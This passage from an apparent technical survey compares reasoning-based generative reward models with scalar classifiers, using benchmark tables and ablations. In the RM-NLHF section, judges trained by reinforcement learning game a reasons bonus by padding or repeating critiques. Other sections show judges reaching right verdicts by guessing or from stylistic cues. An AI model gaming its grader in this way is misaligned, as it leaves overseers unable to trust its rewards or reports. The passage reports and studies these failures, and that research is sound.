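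The trained Qwen-based judges' average score across the three benchmarks rose with size, from 73.9 at 7 billion parameters to 77.8 at 14 billion and 81.2 at 32 billion. The relative improvement over the untrained model also grew roughly linearly with size. Chen and colleagues describe this as strong support for a scaling law, but three sizes are limited evidence for one.

*RM-R1* trained the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model with reasoning limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens and found that accuracy rose with the limit. Each judge had the same limit in training and testing, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of learning to reason at length from the benefit of a higher limit at test time. *Reward Reasoning Model*, a similar project from the same month, varied only the test-time limit and also found that longer reasoning improved accuracy on RewardBench.

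Training was less stable without distillation. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote steadily longer judgments as it learned to reason, but its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. After distillation, the reward rose smoothly, and the judgments became shorter before growing longer again.

Distillation before reinforcement learning has become common. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) also used a small curated dataset to give their model some initial judging ability, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They report better results than classifiers. Chen and colleagues call the initial distillation indispensable, but J1 reached high accuracy without it.

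### RM-R1 against classifiers

INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, had the best average of the classifiers in Chen and colleagues' comparison. The table shows it alongside the two largest RM-R1 judges.

| | INF-ORM 70B | RM-R1 32B, from Qwen instruct | RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 73.0 | 69.8 |
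| RM-Bench | 70.9 | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| RM-Bench, maths | 65.6 | 80.2 | 91.8 |
| RM-Bench, code | 56.8 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 94.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 44.8 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

The classifier, INF-ORM, scores higher than both reasoning judges on RewardBench but lower on RM-Bench, where the gap is largest in maths and code. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. INF-ORM does worse than chance on these, so style often outweighs correctness in its scores. Style affects the reasoning judges' verdicts much less.

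These results do not show how much of the difference comes from reasoning. The classifier is built on Llama and the judges on Qwen, and their training data differ. RM-R1's data included 18,000 pairs about maths and code. The DeepSeek-distilled model had also learned from 800,000 examples before it was trained to judge, which may explain why it is so strong in those subjects. RM-R1 also compares the two answers directly, which a pointwise classifier cannot do.

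The experiment with bare verdicts gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. The Qwen model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned to give verdicts without reasoning scored 75.4 on RM-Bench, 4.5 points above INF-ORM. RM-R1 trained from the same Qwen model leads INF-ORM by 8.2 points, so more than half of that lead appears without reasoning. At the smallest size, 7 billion parameters, the better RM-R1 averaged 73.9 on the three benchmarks, below the 77.5 averaged by an 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier.

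### How J1 makes its own labels

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Instead of using human preference labels, they constructed 22,000 pairs of answers in which one was designed to be worse.

For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer is one that fails to reach the known solution. The other 17,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and most have no single correct answer. For these, a language model slightly alters the user's request and answers the altered version, which produces a worse answer that may still be fluent and sensible. The method is cheap and works for any prompt. However, the pairs mostly test whether an answer does what the user asked, and less often which of two relevant answers people would prefer.

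Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 by applying GRPO directly to the instruct models, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Meta had used the same data to train an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, with two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from fixed pairs of better and worse judgments, while GRPO keeps sampling new judgments from the current judge. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 59.8 on PPE and EvalPlanner scored 54.1. At 70 billion, J1 scored 69.6 and EvalPlanner 67.9, but EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench. Because both judges used the same data and model family, this comparison is better evidence for reinforcement learning than a ranking of published models, though the advantage was small for the larger judge.

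J1 compared better with classifiers on problems with known solutions than on human preferences. On the PPE problems with known solutions, the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 72.9, against 66.7 for a 27-billion-parameter classifier from DeepSeek. On agreement with human votes, the classifier led 68.3 to 66.3. At 8 billion parameters, a classifier called Armo scored 60.9 on PPE overall, slightly above J1, but it was trained on a million pairs.

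### Position bias

A pairwise judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. On JudgeBench, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 67.4% of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3% with them swapped. Averaging the two would hide this gap, so Whitehouse and colleagues also counted how often a judge was right in both orders.

J1 tests three remedies for position bias, a judge's tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the pair. The simplest is to train on every pair in both orders within the same batch. The second is a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge gives the correct verdict in both orders. The third is a pointwise judge, which scores each response separately, so order cannot matter.

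Training a pointwise judge would normally require a correct score for each answer. Whitehouse and colleagues avoided this by having the judge score the two answers of a pair separately, from 0 to 10, and rewarding it if the better answer got the higher score. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, the judge learns to score single answers from relative labels, but the size of the gap between the two scores does not affect the reward. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter judges on the PPE problems with known solutions.

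| Judge | Right in both orders (%) | Flipped verdicts or ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Pairwise J1, one order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Pairwise J1, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Pairwise J1, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Pointwise, before training | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| Pointwise J1 | 53.8 | 9.4 |

Training on both orders changed little on this test. The consistency reward reduced flipped verdicts by about a fifth, while accuracy in a single order fell by less than a point. The pointwise judge had the best results, but this measure is easier for pointwise judges. A pairwise judge that guesses at random is right in both orders 25% of the time, while a pointwise judge that assigns random scores without ties is right 50% of the time. Excluding ties, pointwise J1 was right on about 59% of pairs, the same as pairwise J1 in a single order, so its advantage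 comes from consistency rather than better judgment of quality.

The larger pointwise judge still gave both answers the same score in 13.7% of pairs. Averaging 32 sampled scores per answer resolved most of these ties and raised its accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%. The 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge reached 73.7% with a majority vote over 32 judgments.

### J1's ablations

Whitehouse and colleagues varied several other parts of the training setup for the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge. Asking the judge for scores instead of a verdict, or telling it to plan its evaluation first, made little difference. Removing the KL penalty lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.4 to 69.8. A bonus for more varied output made judgments longer, more repetitive and less accurate.

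They also report that penalising wrong verdicts slightly harmed the judge. Changing the reward for a wrong verdict from 0 to −1 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on RM-Bench and by 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, a test with 205 pairs about following detailed instructions, but raised it by 2.9 on JudgeBench. Under GRPO, however, both schemes produce identical advantages if every output earns one of two rewards. In that case, the differences may be chance variation between training runs, and so may other gaps of a few points in these ablations.

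How much the training helps also depends on the starting model. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a later presentation of J1, applied it to Qwen3-32B, which already reasons before answering. The average over five benchmarks rose by 3.5 points, from 77.3 to 80.8, compared with a gain of 10.7 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On JudgeBench the gain was only 0.6 points. This version was trained on pairwise and pointwise judging together and did better than judges trained on either task alone.

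### Where reasoning helps

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) directly tests whether reasoning improves a judge. It trains DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models with GRPO, without any example judgments, and compares them with DirectJudge, a control trained from the same models and data to give a verdict immediately. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 91.2 on RewardBench and the control 90.4. The reasoning judge led by more on reasoning questions, 98.3 to 90.9, but trailed on difficult chat questions, 81.1 to 85.1.

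Later work on judges that can reason or answer directly shows a similar pattern. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that reasoning helps in maths and code, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It adds little when the better answer is obvious and can do harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a Chinese-language test of legal answers, reasoning usually improved accuracy. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, found that extra reasoning raised the weakest judges' scores by a few points and the strongest judges' scores by almost nothing. The top judges also tended to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote of three scored only about a point higher than the best single judge.

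The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* compares answers in pairs, so the paper also had to turn its verdicts into rewards for single answers. In one experiment, a policy wrote eight answers to each question, the judge compared each answer with four random opponents, and the results were used to give every answer an Elo rating, as in chess. A policy trained on these ratings improved steadily on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the experiment did not compare it with a policy trained on a classifier's rewards. A knockout tournament, which selects only the best of n answers, takes n − 1 comparisons and was almost as accurate as the ratings.

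### A second look and its cost

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning judges often spread their attention over too many criteria. Their branch-and-rethink model, built at NVIDIA, judges in two turns. In the first, it selects the criteria that matter most for the pair of answers, typically two or three from a list of nine, and notes possible problems. In the second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. Without a strict penalty for breaking this format, the model learned to skip the reasoning and output only the verdict.

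The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 84.2 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 81.5 for the best RM-R1, but it started from the newer Qwen3 and used additional training data. The ablations are more informative because they hold the base model and training data fixed. Removing the second turn lowered the RMB score by 3.7 points, and using a second turn with only a generic instruction to reconsider lowered scores by up to 2.8. Adding a third or fourth turn also lowered accuracy. Jiao and colleagues suspect that the judge begins to find errors that are not there.

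They also measured how long each kind of reward model takes per judgment on two H100 graphics processors. INF-ORM took 0.25 seconds, the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 10.3 seconds, and their own 14-billion-parameter judge 15.9 seconds. RM-R1 took about 40 times as long as INF-ORM, a classifier with twice as many parameters. Chen and colleagues point out that the judge can work on one batch of answers while the policy writes the next, so judging need not add to the training time if the two steps take equally long. Running the steps in parallel does not reduce the total computation.

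## DeepSeek-GRM and a classifier trained from the same base model

RM-R1 and the classifiers in its comparison had different base models and training data. DeepSeek ran a closer comparison in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It trained a generative judge called DeepSeek-GRM and a Bradley-Terry classifier from the same model, Google's Gemma-2-27B, on largely the same preference data.

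### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

DeepSeek-GRM starts each judgment with principles, which are weighted criteria chosen for the question. It then writes a critique of the answers and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. When a user wanted to review for a neuroscience exam using analogies, the model assigned weights of 30% each to the depth of the analogies and coverage of the subject, and 20% each to clarity and appeal.

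DeepSeek calls this method pointwise because every answer gets its own score, but the judge normally reads all the answers together, so it can score eight in one call. On RMB's lists of answers, judging the whole list at once changed accuracy by at most half a point compared with judging pairs.

An early experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, an instruct version of Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o and selected because they had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict. On instruction-following questions, the selected principles added only 1.2 points. Selecting them required knowing the correct verdicts, which a judge would not have in practice. The researchers' training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, is meant to teach the judge to write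 good principles itself.

The method begins with rejection sampling. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes several judgments of each set of answers, and the researchers discard those that do not give the best answer the top score. They also drop questions that every judgment got right, as too easy. Because the model misjudges some questions every time, they also ask it for one judgment with the best answer revealed in the prompt. The critiques in these hinted judgments are sometimes less thorough, especially for reasoning questions. The researchers then train Gemma to imitate the remaining judgments, along with about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

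The next stage is GRPO with a rule-based reward. A judgment receives +1 if it scores the answer labelled best strictly higher than every other answer, and −1 otherwise. As with pointwise J1, the size of the gap does not affect the reward. The researchers used a strong KL penalty instead of rewarding correct formatting. They set its coefficient to 0.08, the most stable of the four values they tried and twice the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

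### A split result

The table compares the classifier with DeepSeek-GRM when the judge writes one judgment per question.

| Benchmark | Classifier | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE Correctness (known solutions) | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 |

The judge's average lead of 1.3 points is small compared with the differences on single benchmarks, and it may not be real. The classifier's published RewardBench total is 81.7, but its scores on the benchmark's four parts average 87.1. PairRM, another classifier in the study, has a published total of 87.1, but its part scores average 81.7. The researchers seem to have swapped either the totals or the part scores. If they swapped the totals, the classifier beats the judge on RewardBench, and their overall averages are nearly equal, at 70.0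 and 69.9.

In both sets of detailed scores, the classifier leads on ordinary chat, hard chat and reasoning, and the judge leads only on safety. The RMB results show the same division. The table includes CLoud, a hybrid in which one model writes a critique and another converts the answer and critique into a number.

| Part of RMB | Classifier | CLoud | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, pairs | 83.0 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
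| Helpfulness, lists | 64.0 | 64.7 | 62.3 |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 51.0 | 66.1 | 76.1 |
| Harmlessness, lists | 33.6 | 41.7 | 57.0 |

The judge's advantage on both benchmarks therefore comes from safety questions, where the classifier does little better than chance on pairs. The classifier may have learned that the better answer usually does what the user asks, which is the wrong rule for a harmful request. The judge can add a safety principle when a request calls for one.

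CLoud's scoring model was trained from the same base model and on the same preference pairs as the classifier. On harmless pairs, it scored 15 points higher than the classifier, while the judge scored 25 points higher. CLoud's critiques came from a model trained without reinforcement learning, so much of the judge's advantage on safety may come from writing out reasons, with or without reinforcement learning.

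The general instruction examples are another possible cause, because DeepSeek-GRM and CLoud's critic learned from them and the classifier did not. Leaving them out lowered DeepSeek-GRM's average score after the first training stage from 68.8 to 63.3. The comparison holds the base model and most of the preference data fixed, but not all the training data.

The classifier's biggest lead on PPE Correctness is in programming, where it scored 68.8% and the judge 50.1%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers put the correct solution in the prompt, the judge's accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. The judge can usually tell whether an answer matches a solution it is given, but it often fails to find the solution on its own. Liu and colleagues suggest that classifiers pick up hidden features of the question and answers, while a generative judge has to reason well enough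 to check the answers.

If so, longer reasoning should help. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at much greater length, was tested on a smaller sample and scored 95.6% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM, though R1 scored only 73.3% on safety. RM-R1, which solves a problem before judging the answers, was also strong in maths and code. The weakness may therefore come from DeepSeek-GRM's short critiques and not from generative judges in general.

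### What reinforcement learning added

After rejection sampling, reinforcement learning raised the judge's average from 68.8 to 69.9. Without rejection sampling, it raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7. Each stage alone adds about 2.7 points, but the two together add only 3.8, so the judge learns partly the same thing from both.

Reinforcement learning after rejection sampling added 2.0 points on RMB and 1.5 on RewardBench, but only 0.6 on PPE Preference and 0.2 on PPE Correctness, the two tests on which the classifier scored higher. Training a judge to write critiques without principles lowered its score by 2.4 points, more than reinforcement learning added.

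All these figures come from greedy decoding, in which the judge always writes the most probable next token. Reinforcement learning added only 0.1 points with a single randomly sampled judgment, and 1.3 points with eight sampled judgments combined.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a much larger effect. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy at judging creative writing from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning raised it only to 64.7%. But this judge had an easier task, because a single larger model had labelled all the pairs and the training and test stories came from the same collection, which gave it one consistent set of preferences to learn. DeepSeek-GRM was tested on benchmarks built separately from its training data.

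### Voting

A generative judge can judge the same answers several times and combine the results, which DeepSeek-GRM does by adding up the scores. In one example from the paper, two answers each contain a JavaScript function for computing a number sequence, and one function has an extra term that makes it wrong. The judge wrote three judgments, and a second model, the filter, rated each one.

| Judgment | Score of wrong function | Score of correct function | Filter's rating |
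|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 20 | 27 | |

In judgment 1, the model mistakenly finds an error in both functions and gives them equal scores. In the other two, it identifies the extra term, so the sum favours the correct function. Adding scores also gives a finer scale, because 32 scores from 1 to 10 can sum to anything from 32 to 320. The researchers shuffle the order of the answers before each judgment so that position bias tends to cancel out.

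Repeated sampling doesn't help a classifier, because it generates no text to sample and gives the same answer the same score every time. Adding 32 copies of each score multiplies every score by 32 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Voting would require several different classifiers, each of which has to be trained.

CLoud gained almost as little. Eight votes raised its average by only 0.3 points, because its scores barely changed even when its critiques changed a lot.

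Voting corrects random errors but not consistent ones. If each judgment of a pair is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability of about 0.35, so voting makes the result worse. Adding votes therefore brings smaller and smaller gains, because the remaining errors are mostly consistent ones.

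DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9 with one sampled judgment, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Liu and colleagues report this as a gain of 3.1 points, but a single greedy judgment scores 69.9, and 32 votes improve on it by only 1.1 points. Raychev and colleagues also found only modest gains from 5 or 16 votes.

### The filter is a classifier

Removing bad judgments before the vote helps more. The filter that does this is another copy of Gemma-2-27B, with a scalar output layer. It takes the question, the answers and a written judgment as input, and predicts whether the judgment gives the best answer the top score. By default, only the higher-rated half of the judgments count. In the JavaScript example, dropping judgment 1 would change the totals from 20 and 27 to 12 and 19.

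With the filter, voting over 32 judgments scores 72.8, the best result in the study. The table shows the scores when the filter keeps fewer of those judgments.

| Judgments kept | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no filter) | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 16 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| 8 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| 1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| Classifier alone | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

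The filter is itself a scalar classifier, so the best version of the generative judge depends on one. The more the outcome depends on the filter, the more the results resemble those of the ordinary classifier, with higher accuracy on problems with known solutions and, eventually, lower accuracy on RMB. The filter may be estimating which answer is better and favouring judgments that agree with that estimate. The two kinds of model seem to make different errors, which would explain why a mixture does better than either alone. Liu and colleagues do not report whether adding the ordinary classifier's score to the judge's votes would have worked as well.

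The filtered vote scores 2.9 points higher than a single greedy judgment but needs 32 written judgments and 32 runs of the filter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the computation generative judges require hinders their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. They note that eight judgments can run in parallel, which saves waiting time but not computation. Raychev and colleagues sampled only one judgment for each order of the answers when they trained policies.

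The researchers also compare voting with using a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5, and one judgment from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4. Voting with the smaller model needs less memory, but for judgments of similar length, its 32 runs take more computation than one run of the larger model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

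### Familiar and unfamiliar data

The classifier and the judge may also differ in how well they handle data unlike their training data. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier and a generative model from the same Llama models on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection. They tested both on held-out pairs from that collection and on two other benchmarks. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter models.

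| Test | Classifier | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (familiar) | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| RewardBench (unfamiliar) | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) | 76.0 | 80.3 |

The familiar test has only 1,000 pairs, so chance could produce a gap of 2.5 points, but the 3-billion-parameter models had a similar gap of 3.0 points. The gap on RewardBench is less likely to be due to chance, because it is about six points for both sizes.

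The generative model behind this result learned by supervised training to output a single letter, A or B, for the better answer, so the result does not come from reinforcement learning on verdicts or from reasoning.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier's ranking loss gives such a strong signal that the model overfits. The generative model has to read an instruction and two answers in one text, a harder task that may force it to learn more general patterns. Their own derivation shows that the loss can't be the whole explanation. If z(A) and z(B) are the values that the network assigns to the two letters before converting them into probabilities, then, ignoring all other tokens,

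P(A) = exp(z(A)) / (exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B))) = σ(z(A) − z(B)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with z in place of r, so both models minimise the same kind of loss. But the generative model takes both answers as input at once and keeps its original output layer, while the classifier takes one answer at a time and needs a new output layer, which must be trained.

Keeping the original layer may preserve more of what the model learned before it became a judge, but the evidence from one GRAM experiment is mixed. The researchers trained a classifier to keep generating text as well as scoring answers. At 8 billion parameters, this raised its RewardBench score from 74.1 to 77.4, more than halfway to the generative model's score. At 3 billion, it lowered the score from 72.8 to 71.2.

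Familiarity could also explain DeepSeek's split result, if the preference data covered helpfulness and correctness better than safety. The data included pairs from MATH, a set of competition problems also used as one of the five sources of PPE Correctness. Removing those pairs lowered DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy by 1.3 points on RewardBench's reasoning questions but by 7.9 on hard chat, so training on maths had also improved its judgements in other subjects. The researchers did not repeat this test with the classifier or measure how familiar each benchmark was.

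In the comparisons that the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues cites, generative models beat classifiers trained from the same base model on both familiar and unfamiliar reasoning tasks. In one study, the generative model picked a correct answer from 16 solutions to familiar school maths problems 93.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the classifier.

Generative models can overfit too. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model on a million labelled pairs. The 8-billion-parameter generative model beat the classifier on RM-Bench by 79.2 to 76.0, but it did much worse at picking the best of many answers and at adapting to new tasks. The researchers attribute this to severe overfitting.

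To fix this, they taught the model to write reasons, without using reinforcement learning. They trained a helper model on about 40,000 preferences that people had explained, so that it could justify a given verdict, then used it to add reasons to the million labelled pairs. In three further rounds, the reward model supplied verdicts for 500,000 unlabelled pairs at a time and the helper supplied the reasons. The final model scored 85.7 on RM-Bench. A version that also learned from unlabelled pairs but wrote no reasons scored 80.4, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning. Taking sixteen votes added only 0.4 points.

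Reinforcement learning may not make a judge better on unfamiliar data. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that a judge trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects scored 58.1% on RM-Bench chat questions, which were outside those subjects, compared with 59.4% for its base model. The drop is small enough to be due to chance.

Generative models had a clearer advantage in a related experiment. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares generative and discriminative versions of the value model, the network that PPO uses to predict a policy's reward. The generative version's error was slightly smaller on familiar maths problems and less than half as large on harder competition problems. A reward model faces a similar shift away from familiar data when the policy changes during training.

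## Right verdicts for wrong reasons: two Alibaba studies and DeepSeekMath-V2

RM-R1, J1 and DeepSeek-GRM were all trained by reinforcement learning on one signal, whether the verdict matched a label. A similar signal works well for training models on maths problems, because a wrong method rarely produces the right number, but it is weaker for a judge that chooses between two answers, because lucky guesses are common. In 2026, two groups at Alibaba measured how often judges reach the right verdict without a good reason, then trained judges on their reasons as well as their verdicts.

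### Guessing between two answers

Suppose a judge finds the real flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses on the other 40%. Half of the guesses are correct, so the judge is right on 80% of pairs. An outcome-only reward treats all correct verdicts alike, so a quarter of the rewarded verdicts (20 out of 80) are guesses.

If a judge either knows the answer or guesses, it makes as many correct guesses as errors. With accuracy a, guesses therefore make up (1 − a)/a of its correct verdicts, which is 43% at 70% accuracy and 11% at 90%.

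If the answer were instead a whole number from 0 to 999, as in some maths competitions, fewer than one in a thousand rewarded answers would be a guess. For this reason, developers who train models on maths often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open questions. A pairwise judge cannot avoid the problem, because it always chooses between two options.

Guesses also have a large effect on training, because they tend to produce evenly split groups of judgments, which lead to the largest updates under GRPO. If the written reasons are unrelated to the label, these updates push the judge in random directions and mostly cancel out over many pairs. But if a superficial cue, such as a tidy layout, points to the better answer slightly more often than chance, the updates favoring that cue add up and the judge learns to rely on it.

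### How often the reasons are flawed

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators using HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people chose the better of two answers and explained why. In one example, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. The judge calls both answers factually correct and chooses the first for its structure. The human annotator also chooses the first, but does so because the second answer wrongly blames the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness.

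The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the main arguments from each critique and measure how well the judge's arguments matched the human's. They counted a critique as flawed if the match was poor. The table shows how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, along with the share the guessing formula predicts from each judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique (%) | Predicted by (1 − a)/a (%) |
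|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B, from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 65.0 | 44.2 | 54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4 | 33.6 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1 | 26.1 | 22 |

The formula gives roughly the right size and order, but real judges don't always either know the answer or guess. They can be misled, which adds errors without adding a matching number of lucky guesses, or they can choose the better answer because of a minor fault. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the same researchers found that models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

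The measured rates may be too high, because a judge can have a valid reason that the annotator did not mention. Wang and colleagues checked their measure against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. When Gemini compared each critique with the human one, its results matched 45 of the labels. When it assessed whether each critique was correct without seeing the human one, its results matched only 36. Grading a judge's reasons is therefore hard even for a strong model, and comparing them with a person's reasons helps a lot.

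### A bonus for matching human reasons

Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus to the usual reward. A wrong verdict earns 0, a correct verdict earns 1, and a correct verdict whose critique matches the human critique earns 1 + λ, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Output in the wrong format earns −1.

The match is measured by the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the judge's arguments that the human also made, and recall R, the share of the human's arguments that the judge found:

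F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The judge gets the bonus only if its F1 score is above 0.5. If the human gave two arguments and the judge gives three, of which one matches, then precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the judge gets no bonus. If two match, F1 is 0.8 and the judge gets the bonus.

The judges exploited the bonus. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the judge wrote far too many critiques, which made it more likely that some would match. When they rewarded F1, the judge began repeating the same critique after long training, so the researchers changed the scoring prompt to give repetitive critiques a score of zero. A judge trained by reinforcement learning is a policy, so it can exploit the model that grades its reasons.

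The bonus also lets training use groups in which every verdict is correct, as long as only some of the judgments earn it. Such groups would otherwise be wasted, but with the bonus, training favours the better-argued judgments.

Human-written reasons are expensive to collect. For *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of judges in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators an average of $25 an hour. Annotators compared each pair of answers on five criteria and wrote a reason for each criterion, which took about 12 minutes and cost about $5 per pair. At this rate, annotating the 164,062 pairs used to train RM-NLHF would cost about $820,000 in wages.

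Only 36,255 of those pairs, all from HelpSteer3, came with human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict whether a critique would earn the bonus. MetaRM is a copy of the judge with a scalar output layer, like the filter that DeepSeek-GRM uses to discard bad judgments. Its accuracy fell as the judge's critiquing style changed during training, so the researchers kept updating it on the pairs with human critiques. In a smaller experiment, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 53.5% accuracy when only pairs with human critiques could earn a bonus, 54.9% with a fixed MetaRM and 55.5% with an updated one.

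### What RM-NLHF gained

Wang and colleagues' main 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks when trained without the bonus. They report 64.8% with the bonus, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The bonus raised the score on all seven benchmarks. Giving the bonus for wrong verdicts as well lowered the average to 62.8%.

How RM-NLHF compares with classifiers depends on model size. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier averaged 68.7% on the same benchmarks, well above the smaller RM-NLHF judge. The 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF judge averaged 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of the much larger classifier INF-ORM. RM-R1 with 32 billion parameters averaged 70.4%. These models were trained on different data, so their ranking is only weak evidence of the bonus's value.

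The bonus had a clearer effect when the researchers used the judges to select a policy's answers or train on them. Without selection, a 7-billion-parameter policy solved 77.1% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval+. The table shows its score when each judge picked the best of several answers.

| Answers to choose from | Outcome-only judge | RM-NLHF judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
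| 4 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| 8 | 75.0 | 86.0 |

The outcome-only judge's selections were slightly worse than no selection. That decline is small enough to be due to chance, but the 11-point gap at eight answers probably is not. On MATH-500, the gap at eight answers was only 1.6 points.

Wang and colleagues also trained two copies of the policy for 100 steps, one with each judge. Four strong language models then compared the policies' answers on Arena-Hard. On average, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons and the other won 39.4%, with the rest tied. The winning policy wrote shorter answers, so length does not explain its advantage.

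### Measuring rationale consistency

The second Alibaba study uses a more detailed measure of whether a judge's reasons match a person's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, spread evenly over general chat, code, science and maths, and multilingual tasks. They had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate, specific criticisms and drop vague remarks such as "better overall". They kept pairs with three to seven criticisms, with an average of 4.4.

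The judge being tested lists its five most important reasons. Another language model compares them with the human items and gives each possible match a score from 0 to 1, with 0 for vague reasons. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human item, so a single broad complaint cannot count several times. The judge's score on a pair is

total score of the best matching / number of human items,

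and the average over all pairs is its rationale consistency.

In one example, a user wants advertisements of up to 100 characters for something called Tips, with the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress. The annotators preferred the second answer. They noted that the first left out the name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer, but o3 found three of these four points and o3-mini found none. Instead, o3-mini praised the second answer for its emoji and for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", without checking their length.

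Among the 19 models tested, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models scored around 0.4 on rationale consistency. The score reflects how many of the annotators' points a judge found, so 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the judge's reasons were wrong. A judge could make five sound points that the annotators didn't make and still score zero. GPT-5's instructions were also to keep only criticisms, so a judge gets little credit for noticing what an answer does well.

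The measure is reasonably stable. Two matching models gave nearly identical scores, and the ranking of judges was similar on 207 creative-writing pairs that other people had annotated.

Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe a judge reaching the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals so that they will not change it. The paper provides no evidence of such intent, and its results can be explained without it.

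### Training on reasons and verdicts together

Wang, Liu and colleagues then used the human items in training. They multiplied the outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, by a score for the reasons. This score is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. For each matching reason, they calculated the share of reasons up to that point in the list that match, then added these shares and divided by the number of human items.

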